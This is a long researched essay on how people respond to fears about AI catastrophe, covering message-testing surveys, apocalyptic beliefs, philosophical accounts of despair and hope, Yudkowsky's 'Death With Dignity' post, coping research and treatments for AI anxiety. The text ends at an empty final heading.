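In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) aimed to find out which messages about the dangers of AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

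Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the lowest-performing theme in every group.

Asking people to choose between messages is a good way to rank them, but it can't show that any of them works. One theme would come first and another last even if all 18 messages moved people, or if none did. The test had no group that saw no message, so it doesn't show that messages about extinction make people withdraw. Most of its authors work for advocacy organisations and had a strategy to recommend, although the forced choices left them less room to favour it than an open interview would have.

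Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low ranking. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. They also mention an awkward case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and, they say, influenced public opinion. They argue that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made that danger familiar.

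Witte's theory suggests a fourth reason. People may see ways to protect their children from a chatbot, but not ways to prevent extinction. Focus group findings about jobs complicate this explanation. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Apparently, believing that they can respond individually can make people less likely to act collectively.

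An average ranking can also hide a few strong reactions. A message about extinction that bores almost everyone may still achieve a lot if it persuades one reader to spend years on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved existing AI safety campaigners to act.

### People who already expect the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from five religious groups and a nonreligious one. They asked how soon participants expected the world to end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. About three in ten thought the world would end in their lifetime.

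The researchers then randomly assigned participants to answer questions about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological category included AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate it, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the three extreme actions: spending 10% of the country's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

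UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* found that people who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action to prevent them. The same was true of people who thought humans would cause the end, but people who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support such action. People who felt more personal control were also more supportive.

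These results fit the idea that people act when they believe human effort counts, and they count against the idea that dread alone makes people give up. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, but these are correlations, and other differences between people could still explain them. The researchers were also puzzled that people who thought the end would be good tolerated the risks more, yet supported more extreme action.

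Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who believe they have a role to play, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. A sense of control may therefore comfort people as well as move them to act.

Support for extreme action also doesn't show that people will do anything useful. Someone can favour martial law in a survey without spending any time on the problem, and overthrowing the government would do little to make AI safer. Only about a fifth of the participants, roughly 280 people, answered questions about technological risks, so the study offers limited evidence about AI in particular.

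People may not fully believe what they tell pollsters about the end of the world. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of people around the world said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have visited their loved ones or taken out loans they never expected to repay. Some people who seem to have withdrawn because they expected doom may never have believed it was coming.

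### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what people compared and in how close the researchers came to observing action.

| Study | What differed between participants | Closest measure of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menon and Zhang | Arrival date in a forecast, or no forecast | Support for policies |
| Granulo and colleagues | AI replaces jobs or creates them | Stated willingness to engage politically |
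| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's statement, or none | Stated willingness to sign a petition |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Nothing planned; everyone compared messages | Choice of the most compelling message |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | One of 11 climate interventions, or none | Tedious work in return for trees |
| Billet and colleagues | Existing beliefs about the end of the world | Support for extreme action |

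The two experiments on jobs conflict most sharply. In one, people who read that AI would replace jobs were less willing to engage than people who read that it would create them. In the other, people who read the pessimistic politician were, if anything, more willing to sign a petition than people who read the optimistic one. Efficacy may explain the difference, because the pessimistic politician described a response and the petition gave people a way to support it, whereas a bare prediction that AI will replace workers offers neither. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their wording, countries and measures.

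Findings on support for policy also seem to conflict. The pessimistic statement clearly increased demand for intervention, while Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change policy support. But Menon and Zhang asked about specific policies, and Battiston and colleagues found that support for particular policies was much harder to shift than the general view that politicians should do something. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people who see AI as replacing workers favour taxing and regulating it, though people can want a regulation and still doubt that it is worth campaigning for.

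Stated intentions are a poor measure of action. Almost 43% of participants in the petition experiment said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably put some people off. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed the number who signed.

The effects may also fade quickly. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their views on policy. People who feel helpless about AI usually encounter alarming news repeatedly, and none of these experiments reproduces that.

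None of the AI experiments tried to change how helpless people felt and then observed what they did, which is the most important gap in the evidence. A few researchers have measured something close to helplessness. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults that measured collective efficacy, among other outcomes, but the messages they tested were about bias in AI systems.

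A direct test would have four groups. One would read about a serious danger from AI, another about something people can do together to influence AI, a third about both, and a fourth about neither. The researchers would then give everyone a real opportunity to act and follow up some months later. If dread leads people to withdraw only when they see no way to respond, the group that read only about the danger should do the least.

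Such a test would have to be large. If 3% of people normally act, as with the petitions, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. Four groups would take more than 21,000 people, nearly twice as many as in the largest of the AI experiments. This helps explain why researchers usually ask people what they would do rather than track what they do.

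## When despair or hope is justified

Researchers could know exactly how dread affects people's behavior without knowing whether it fits the situation. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly, even if it isn't useful.

### Why fear fits sooner than despair

To fear something is to see it as dangerous, and something can be dangerous without being likely to do harm. If one flight in twenty crashed, passengers would have good reason to be afraid, even though most would land safely. Fear of AI can therefore be fitting for someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 5%.

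Menges and Altehenger (2025) describe despair in *The Value of Climate Despair* as an intense emotion in which a person sees a great loss as certain, as very likely, or as something that has already happened. It is painful and often saps motivation. A woman on the Pacific atoll of Kiritimati may despair because she expects rising seas to drive her from her home, and people near Valencia may despair over the relatives and houses they lost in the 2024 floods.

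In *Despair*, Milona and Stockdale (2025) treat despair as a form of sadness. Sadness represents a loss, and despair represents the loss of one's reasons to take a desired outcome seriously. The person still wants the outcome, but believes or feels that it won't happen and sees no point in pursuing it or preparing for it. A writer who despairs of ever publishing a book sees no point in writing for publication.

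Helplessness alone isn't enough for despair on this account. Milona and Stockdale imagine an injured athlete whose team is in the championship. She can no longer help, but she may happily cheer from the sofa because she thinks the team can still win.

Menges and Altehenger also discuss a rival theory by the philosopher Anh-Quân Nguyen, who ties despair to a loss of agency. In his view, people in despair see a situation as one that no action can change. Menges and Altehenger object that people can despair of a coming disaster while thinking that some action has a very small chance of preventing it.

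Each account suggests a test for despair about AI.

| Account | What despair represents | When despair about AI would be fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menges and Altehenger | A great loss that is certain, very likely or already suffered | AI has caused such a loss or very probably will |
| Milona and Stockdale | A desired outcome that won't happen, with one's reasons to take it seriously decisively defeated | The good outcome won't happen, and there is no point in pursuing it or preparing for it |
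| Nguyen | A situation closed to intervention | Nothing the person can do will affect it |

If the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, despair of humanity's survival fails the first two tests, though fear is clearly fitting. At 95%, despair passes the first test but may still fail the second, because cutting the risk to 93% could be well worth the effort, and then the reasons to pursue survival aren't defeated. Under Nguyen's test, the size of the risk matters much less than whether people can change the course of AI (premise 2) and whether one person's contribution counts (premise 3).

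Whether despair is justified also depends on what the person despairs of. Someone who wants AI development to stop permanently has fairly strong grounds for despair, since the leading companies and the American president all reject the idea. Their opposition doesn't justify despair about making AI safer, which companies have already done to a small degree.

Despair about one thing can spread to another. Milona and Stockdale describe a climate scientist who has lost custody of her children and begins to wonder what the point of her research is without them. Her reasons for doing the research are as good as before, but in her grief they no longer seem to justify it. Something similar may have happened to bethhw, who feared for the world and then could see little point in saving money, though she still had reason to save.

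### What hope requires

On the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. This explains why nobody hopes for what they know will happen or know is impossible. But many philosophers think the account is incomplete, and Milona and Stockdale discuss an example from Adrienne Martin that shows why.

Two patients with terminal cancer join a trial of an experimental drug. Both want to be cured and know the chance is about 1%. Bess clings to that chance and calls it her lifeline. Alan thinks a cure isn't worth considering and takes part only to help future patients. The standard account implies that both hope to be cured, even though Alan despairs of a cure.

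Ariel Meirav explains the difference between hope and despair by how a person sees outside influences, such as other people or God. A hopeful person sees at least one as favourable, while a despairing person sees them all as unfavourable. This explains how someone with no influence over AI can hope that engineers and officials will do their jobs well. It works less well when the outcome depends only on the person who hopes or despairs. An employee may hope to find the courage to report his boss's crimes, or despair of finding it, without thinking that any outside influence is relevant.

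Martin thinks Alan and Bess differ in what they believe a 1% chance of a cure permits. Bess treats it as good enough reason to imagine being cured and plan for it, and Alan doesn't. Milona and Stockdale agree that hope involves reasons but compare it to perception. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a possibility can feel encouraging to someone who doubts that it should, or hopeless to someone who believes there is good reason to keep trying.

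Jack Kwong distinguishes hoping from being hopeful. In his view, people hope when they consciously entertain a desire for something they think possible, and they are hopeful when their thoughts about its chances are mostly positive. This would allow someone to hope and despair at once. Milona and Stockdale object that noticing you will want a parking space this evening isn't the same as hoping for one while circling the block. But they accept that hope can coexist with despair, as when someone who has given up on finding love admits that part of them still hopes.

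### Two people who both say 30%

Suppose Maya and Tom each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and both badly want to avoid it, but Maya is hopeful and Tom is in despair. The standard account defines hope in terms of belief and desire, which Maya and Tom share, so it can't explain the difference.

Maya's hope is reasonable. A 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe is enough to justify it, and a much smaller chance would be too. Her hope would be a mistake only if it led her to treat the good outcome as certain and neglect sensible precautions.

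Tom's despair doesn't fit his own estimate. If he despairs about the catastrophe, he feels that it is nearly certain, even though he thinks it is less likely than not. He is like a passenger who believes the plane is safe but feels sure it will crash. This doesn't make him foolish, because people can't stop despairing just by deciding to. Milona and Stockdale describe a medical student at the top of her class, with supportive family and friends, who believes she will finish her training but despairs of finishing it anyway.

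Tom could object that a 30% chance of killing 8 billion people is as bad as certain death for 2.4 billion. The expected number of deaths is the same, and that is a strong argument for being afraid and for making large sacrifices to reduce the risk, but it doesn't make the catastrophe any more likely.

His despair is easier to defend if he is horrified that companies and governments are willing to run a 30% risk at all. On his estimate they are already doing so, and he may reasonably see that as a great moral failure. He and Maya then don't disagree, because her hope is about how things will turn out, not about how people have behaved.

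Julia Mosquera and Kirsti Jylhä make a similar point about climate change. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Shame or hope?*, Mosquera asks whether she can enjoy a warm summer day or should worry about what is causing the heat. She thinks both reactions can be rational because they respond to different aspects of climate change.

If Maya and Tom both put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, they would be much more like Bess and Alan. Tom's despair would be fitting by Menges and Altehenger's test, and Maya could still hope without deceiving herself. Neither theory specifies how likely a loss must be for despair to be fitting, so thoughtful people could disagree at 70% or 80%.

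### Whether people owe the situation their distress

Mosquera and Jylhä (2022), in *How to Feel About Climate Change?*, observe that people are often unsure of the right way to feel, and that the public argues about it. One source of the uncertainty is the thought that a terrible situation calls for distress, whether or not the distress helps.

Menges and Altehenger give this thought some support. They imagine a person who loses loved ones and a house in a flood, and wakes the next morning with new desires that suit the circumstances. Such a person would suffer less but would seem cold, even frightening. In their view, someone who grieves for a friend recognises how bad the death is in a way that someone who calmly judges it to be bad does not. They consider this recognition valuable in itself. Despair also shows what a person cares about.

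They don't conclude that anyone ought to despair, and there are good reasons not to. People can't start or stop despairing at will, so it would be odd to demand it. If distress had to be proportional to the possible loss, nobody could feel enough for the deaths of 8 billion people. And a calm researcher who works late on AI safety may care as much as a friend who lies awake worrying. So distress isn't a mistake just because it helps nobody, and a person who feels little of it hasn't failed in a duty.

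Mosquera and Jylhä warn against turning differences in feeling into a public dispute. Jylhä says such a dispute may lead people to distrust one another's motives and then hold back from acting together.

Menges and Altehenger also suggest that despair can be useful. Studies have found that sad people deliberate longer and rely less on stereotypes, so despair might give people a pause to rethink their plans. The authors admit that this is partly armchair reasoning. They describe despair as much more intense than ordinary sadness, so findings about sadness may not carry over.

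Menges and Altehenger have some evidence from political movements that despair can accompany activism. The sociologist Deborah Gould argues that widespread despair preceded and accompanied the rise of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the mid-1980s. In three studies of people who supported racial equality or climate justice, Lucy Bird and colleagues found that those with more political despair also took more conventional action, such as signing petitions and attending peaceful demonstrations. But these people already supported a cause, and strong commitment could explain both their despair and their activism. Menges and Altehenger accept that someone may have good reason to overcome despair even when it is fitting, for example if it leads to clinical depression.

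### How much depends on temperament

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher whose warnings alarmed bethhw, has argued that disposition and mood, rather than technical disagreements, make people optimistic or pessimistic about AI. He attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed", according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025).

This is plausible for people like Maya and Tom, who share the same forecast, but less convincing as an explanation of why forecasts differ. Fisher and Severini traced disagreements over whether advanced AI will transform society at all to assumptions about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. People can argue about these assumptions whatever their mood. But they set aside whether the transformation would be good or bad, so Fisher and Severini's findings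 don't directly contradict Hinton.

Forecasters also change their minds when they get new evidence. Lifland moved his forecast dates earlier around the time of METR's report on Anthropic, and a sudden change in temperament is unlikely to explain that.

People's hope or despair may also depend on the groups they spend time in. The anthropological study *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* describes optimism at a gathering of transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend human limits, and despair in an online group preoccupied with superintelligence. Despairing groups may make their members gloomier, or they may attract people who are already gloomy.

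Even if Hinton is right about where his worry comes from, his arguments could still be sound. His remark is a reason to check them without relying on how they feel, and the same goes for the arguments of cheerful people.

### Acting without expecting success

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a post that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. The title was partly a joke, but he seriously argued that humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI were so low that doubling them would take them "from 0% to 0%". He thought people would struggle to stay motivated by a goal they would almost certainly miss, so he proposed that they instead aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

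He didn't mean that people should stop trying. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds, although its effect on the probability varies enormously.

| Chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
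| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The scale shows progress that a rounded percentage would hide, but it is a poor guide to what that progress is worth. The gain in the third row would save more than a thousand times as many lives in expectation as the gain in the first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% probability that the chance of survival is 0.01% and a 10% probability that it is 33.3%. An action that would double the odds only in the hopeful case adds about 1.67 percentage points to the expected chance of survival, while one that would double them only in the bleak case adds about 0.009. Even a pessimist should therefore put a good deal of effort into plans that would work if the pessimism were mistaken.

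Yudkowsky warns that people who assume one convenient thing after another to make a plan work can end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He thinks dignity includes continuing to live mentally in the world one believes to be real, even if it is sad.

The main objection to Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" slogan is that it spreads despair. In a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, LessWrong user landfish accepts the strategy but finds the name depressing, since the phrase usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. A leading alignment researcher had told landfish that they were less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Other readers reacted differently, including one who said Yudkowsky's post had convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves. These are too few reactions to tell which effect was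 more common.

Landfish prefers to talk about playing to one's "outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Outs are the unlikely draws that could still win a game for a player who is losing badly. The player knows that defeat is likely but concentrates on winning, and plays as if one of those draws will come. Commenters pointed out that card players can often work out what their outs are, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. Someone who mistakes a reckless scheme for the last remaining out could ruin better ones, and a hundred people who each pursue their own might get in one another's way. Landfish answered that crazy or violent plans are usually bad plans, and admitted not knowing of any outs yet.

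Whether Yudkowsky's position counts as despair depends on the theory. If his estimate is right, a terrible loss is nearly certain, so despair would be fitting on Menges and Altehenger's account. But a person who follows his advice still sees a point in raising the odds of survival, so their reasons to pursue it aren't defeated in Milona and Stockdale's sense. Alan acts without hope in another way, by joining the trial for the sake of other patients. Yudkowsky's institute didn't give up either, but moved from technical alignment research to policy and public communication, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

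Yudkowsky told readers not to get their hopes up. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt, writing mainly about climate change in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), thinks pessimists can keep their hope. A pessimist in her sense doesn't expect things to go well but, unlike a fatalist, doesn't claim to know that they will go badly. Such a person can work for a better future because it is worth working for. Van der Lugt worries more about easy optimism, since people who assume things will work out may do little to help.

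Hopeful pessimism is consistent with the theories of hope above. Milona and Stockdale say that someone can be pessimistic about finding a job and still hope to find one. Bess is a hopeful pessimist about her cure. Another hopeful pessimist, landfish, writes that "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive."

One risk of hopeful pessimism is that people who work for a cause because it is right, whatever its chances, have less reason to notice when their efforts achieve nothing. A campaigner might spend ten years on a hopeless petition and feel that she has done her duty, when her help would have been more useful on a dull state bill. Hopeful pessimism can keep her going, but she still has to compare how much good each effort is likely to do.

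## How people cope and what helps

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have to live with that expectation, whether or not it justifies despair. Psychologists define coping as what people think and do to manage a threat or the distress it causes. Someone can judge a danger correctly and still cope badly with it, for example by staying up late every night reading forecasts.

### Changing the problem, managing the feeling and finding meaning

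Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, whose theory shaped most later research, distinguished problem-focused coping, in which people try to change the cause of their stress, from emotion-focused coping, in which they try to change how they feel about it. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their beliefs, values and goals to keep going through prolonged stress, according to *Identifying Types of Eco-Anxiety, Eco-Guilt, Eco-Grief, and Eco-Coping in a Climate-Sensitive Population*. A translator who fears that AI will take her work might retrain as a court interpreter, talk to friends until she feels calmer, or decide that translating a novel well is worth doing however long the profession lasts.

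Emotion-focused coping includes very different behaviours. *Eco-anxiety in children*, a review of how children react to climate change, lists denial, distraction and seeking support from other people in this category. Whether researchers find that emotion-focused coping helps may therefore depend on which of these behaviours they measured.

The Swedish researcher Maria Ojala has studied how young people cope with climate change, which, like transformative AI, is a worldwide threat that no individual can remove. She surveyed 293 twelve-year-olds for *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012) and 321 adolescents for *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (2013). In both groups she found problem-focused coping, meaning-focused coping and playing down the threat. Those who focused on the problem or on meaning felt more able to help the environment and did more for it, while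 those who played down the threat felt less able and did less.

In her lecture slides *Psychology and Climate* (2025), Ojala reports that young people who used problem-focused coping were more engaged but had lower well-being. She therefore asks whether another way of coping can go with both engagement and well-being, and her main candidate is meaning-focused coping. One student she quotes reasons that "Nobody can do everything, but everyone can do a little."

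These are correlations, so they don't show that one way of coping makes people more active or less happy. Young people who worry a lot might both try harder to solve the problem and feel worse.

Some meaning-focused coping also depends on a hopeful prediction. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* describes a questionnaire that measures it partly by whether children agree with the statement "I have faith in humanity; we can fix climate change." Someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster couldn't honestly agree with a similar statement about AI. They could still find meaning in work they think is right or in looking after other people, since neither requires expecting a good outcome.

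### Whether coping should match control

Folkman, Schaefer and Lazarus proposed that people adjust better when their way of coping fits the amount of control they think they have. *Physical function and quality of well-being in fibromyalgia* explains that this "goodness-of-fit" hypothesis predicts problem-focused coping will work better when people see a situation as controllable, and emotion-focused coping when they don't. By this rule, an accountant worried about AI should learn the new software her firm is adopting, but work on her own reaction to the news that a distant laboratory has trained a larger model.

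An early test, *Interaction of Cognitive Appraisals of Stressful Events and Coping* (Forsythe and Compas, 1987), partly supported the hypothesis. Students had more psychological symptoms when their coping didn't fit a major life event, for example when they tried to change something they saw as beyond their control. The pattern didn't hold for everyday hassles.

*Coping Flexibility and Psychological Adjustment to Stressful Life Changes*, by Cheng, Lau and Chan, combined studies from 1978 to 2013 on whether people who adapt their coping to circumstances are better adjusted. In studies that measured how well people's strategies fit the situation, the average correlation between fit and adjustment was 0.27, which means fit accounted for about 7% of the differences in adjustment between people. Having a wide range of strategies had a correlation of only 0.12, so choosing a suitable strategy may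 matter more than knowing many. Results varied widely between studies.

In *Coping Flexibility* (2024), Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn asked 75 students to describe each day's most stressful event for a week, along with how much control they had over its outcome, how they coped and how depressed they felt. Following the same people from day to day makes it less likely that lasting differences in personality explain the results. On unusually stressful days, students who used more emotion-focused coping than they normally did felt less depressed if they had little control over the event, and more depressed if they had a lot. But the corresponding result for problem-focused coping wasn't statistically significant.

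The emotion-focused coping in that study consisted of acceptance, humour, religion, emotional support and looking for a positive side. It didn't include denial, so the results don't support pretending a threat doesn't exist. The students also reported their coping and mood at the same time each evening, and a good mood may make it easier to joke about a bad day.

Other research counts against the hypothesis. *The Coping Circumplex Model* cites studies in which active coping was associated with better outcomes even when people felt they had little control. During one war, planning and other active coping were unrelated to anxiety, but people who had coped this way were less distressed afterwards. Studies of people with chronic illnesses have had mixed results, and most measured coping and health only once.

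When people have little control over a problem, there is better evidence for acceptance and support than for giving up on it. Someone who expects their campaigning to achieve very little doesn't have to stop to protect their mental health, though they may suffer if campaigning is their only way of coping.

Most of this research measured perceived control, not actual control. If someone wrongly believes that nothing can influence AI companies and works on accepting that, their coping fits the control they think they have. They may well feel better, but they will also miss chances to help. In an experiment that Cheng and colleagues describe, people with a strong sense of control tended to make the opposite mistake, using problem-solving even when they couldn't control the task. They had more severe stress symptoms than people who coped more flexibly.

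### What clinicians see

Therapists have begun to say that AI comes up regularly in their work. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career and that it troubled even clients outside the technology industry, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists interviewed for CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), said that more of their clients were anxious about AI.

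These reports can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out everyone who worries about AI without seeing a therapist. Some clients may also talk about AI because it is in the news, when in another year they would have worried about something else.

In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, the psychiatrist Jo (2026) reviews what is known about AI anxiety and how to treat it. Jo describes it as a response to stress that can worsen existing problems such as depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and Jo doesn't propose making it one. The review covers fears of failing to keep up with the technology, losing one's job and role, opaque systems that make decisions about people, machines that seem human, and catastrophe.

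There is still little direct evidence of harm. In a survey of 217 Romanian adults that Jo cites, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the differences in anxiety. The survey used a general measure of stress from technology, so it provides little evidence about people who fear extinction. It also measured people only once, so it can't show that AI made anyone ill.

Jo recommends several established treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to examine their thoughts, test them against evidence and stop avoiding what they fear. A patient who avoids AI might begin by using it to organise a schedule or summarise a document. This could help someone who is afraid of falling behind at work, but a chatbot's success at such tasks is no evidence about whether a later system will kill everyone.

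The therapy also has to replace a frightening thought with an accurate one. Jo suggests that a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job could instead think that it may automate some tasks while their judgement and relationships remain crucial. That may be true of a senior nurse, but a therapist can't promise it to a junior programmer when forecasts differ so widely. Similarly, a therapist has no good grounds for calling a patient's 10% estimate of extinction risk irrational when a senior researcher at Anthropic has publicly given a higher figure.

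Other treatments depend less on the forecast. Meaning-centred therapy addresses the belief that losing a job would make someone worthless by exploring what else gives their life value. The Week relays similar advice from Psychology Today about distinguishing goals from values. A student whose goal is to become a radiologist may have to give it up if machines take over the work, but if she values caring for sick people, she will probably find other ways to do it.

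### Fear of nuclear war and later mental health

Doctors have too little experience with AI anxiety to know its long-term effects. The closest long-term evidence is *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), a study of Finnish teenagers that began just before the 1991 Gulf War. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues asked pupils at ten schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. About five years later, they gave 626 of them a questionnaire on recent symptoms of anxiety, depression and strain, and treated a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder.

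| Fear of nuclear war as a teenager | People | Scored 5 or more later | Odds compared with "never", after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (95% interval 0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (95% interval 1.26–3.21) |

Before adjustment, 42% of people who were frequently afraid scored high, about 1.7 times the share among those who were never afraid. Twice the odds is not the same as twice the risk. For the middle group, the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance.

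Frightened teenagers might have gone on to have more problems anyway, because of their temperament or circumstances. Poikolainen and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by sex, age, social class, self-esteem, recent life events, social support, physical symptoms, a general tendency to depression or anxiety, or the ways the teenagers defended themselves against unpleasant feelings. In their final analysis, only general anxiety and "immature" defences, such as denial and blaming others, were linked to later problems alongside fear of war. The odds of problems were about 4.5 times as high in the most anxious group as in the least anxious, a much stronger link than the one with fear of war.

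The researchers excluded 23 people who had already used mental health services, but some of the others may have had untreated problems. Fewer than half of the original pupils agreed to take part in the follow-up, although they differed little from the rest. The outcome was a questionnaire score, not a doctor's diagnosis. Poikolainen and colleagues conclude that frequent fear may help cause later disorders or may just be a sign of vulnerability. Either possibility would be a reason to ask a frightened teenager how they are doing.

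Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found a similar link among 3,091 adults three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression. But this was a single survey, and depression may make people more afraid of war.

### When to get professional help

Worry about AI calls for professional help when it starts to damage a person's life. Jo's warning signs include worse performance at work or school, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people. Jo also tells clinicians to look for compulsive searching for news about AI, and for beliefs about AI surveillance or control that no evidence can change. Chatbots can offer temporary comfort, but Jo warns that vulnerable people may come to rely on them instead of friends, family or treatment.

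Treatment can relieve distress even if the fear behind it turns out to be correct, so nobody has to show that their fear is irrational before asking for help.

Anyone having thoughts of suicide needs help immediately, whatever they believe about AI. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In Britain and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services, and a friend can make the call and stay with them. An organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, warns that activists who keep telling themselves they have only three years left can become so exhausted that they see an upside to dying. Anyone who talks this way also needs help immediately, even if they say it as a joke.

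### How well the common advice works

Much of the advice about AI anxiety comes from treatments for other kinds of distress. Jo writes that intervention studies on AI anxiety are limited and that researchers still need to develop and validate treatments for it. None of the trials described below concerned AI.

The Matthewses' first suggestion is to limit how much one reads about AI. Jo recommends choosing a few reliable sources, setting a time limit and not searching before bed. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022*, a survey of Czech students, found only a weak correlation between fear of nuclear war and how often they followed news of the war, and this may be because frightened people sought out more news. In a better test, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in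 2018. Those users felt slightly better afterwards, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about the news.

For someone who checks AI forecasts all day, giving up frightening articles about AI could have a larger or smaller effect than giving up Facebook. The loss of knowledge probably matters less than it seems, because few people make decisions that depend on today's AI news, and the forecasters they follow publish major revisions only a few times a year.

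Focusing on what one can control has some support from a trial in a different population. Margaret Chesney, Folkman and their colleagues (2003) taught HIV-positive men to separate the stresses they could change from those they couldn't, and to choose a suitable way of coping with each. The men's stress and burnout fell more than in a comparison group that received information about HIV. But the training taught several skills in a supportive group, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from matching the way of coping to whether the stress could be changed.

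This advice can also be too narrow. If people list only what they can control alone, they leave out everything that requires other people, including most of what could influence AI. A more useful list would include small contributions to joint efforts, such as editing a campaign's leaflet.

The best evidence for acceptance comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, which Jo also recommends. Patients learn to notice "I am having the thought that AI will make me worthless" without treating the thought as a fact, and to act on what they value while still anxious. Joanna Arch and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 128 people with anxiety disorders to this therapy or to cognitive behavioural therapy, and both groups improved by similar amounts. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come with time, although other trials have found that both therapies do better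 than a waiting list.

Acceptance-based therapy may suit fear of AI particularly well because the therapist and patient don't have to agree on the probability of disaster. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can both decide to have dinner with their children without checking the news. This is a reason to test the therapy for AI anxiety, but it doesn't show that the therapy works.

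The evidence for collective action is weaker because it comes mainly from surveys about climate change. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* reports on research that followed some young people for up to three years. It concludes that acting for the environment can increase distress if that is all a person does, because no individual can solve the problem. It recommends building trust in what communities can do. *A wise person plants a tree*, a study of climate emotions in Poland, also distinguishes individual action, which may add to distress, from collective action, which may reduce it and give people a sense of purpose.

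People who join groups may have been less distressed or less lonely to begin with. To rule this out, researchers would have to invite a random selection of worried people to join a campaign and compare them with worried people who weren't invited. The kind of group may also matter. Meeting weekly to plan a letter to a legislator and then going to the pub together might help people, while exchanging alarming forecasts every hour in an online chat might not.

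Researchers often recommend ways of coping before testing them. *Conceptualizing Young People's Experiences of Climate Change Awareness* identified 52 strategies for coping with climate distress, and reports that most papers listing several of them were speculative.

### How people who expect AI soon live with it

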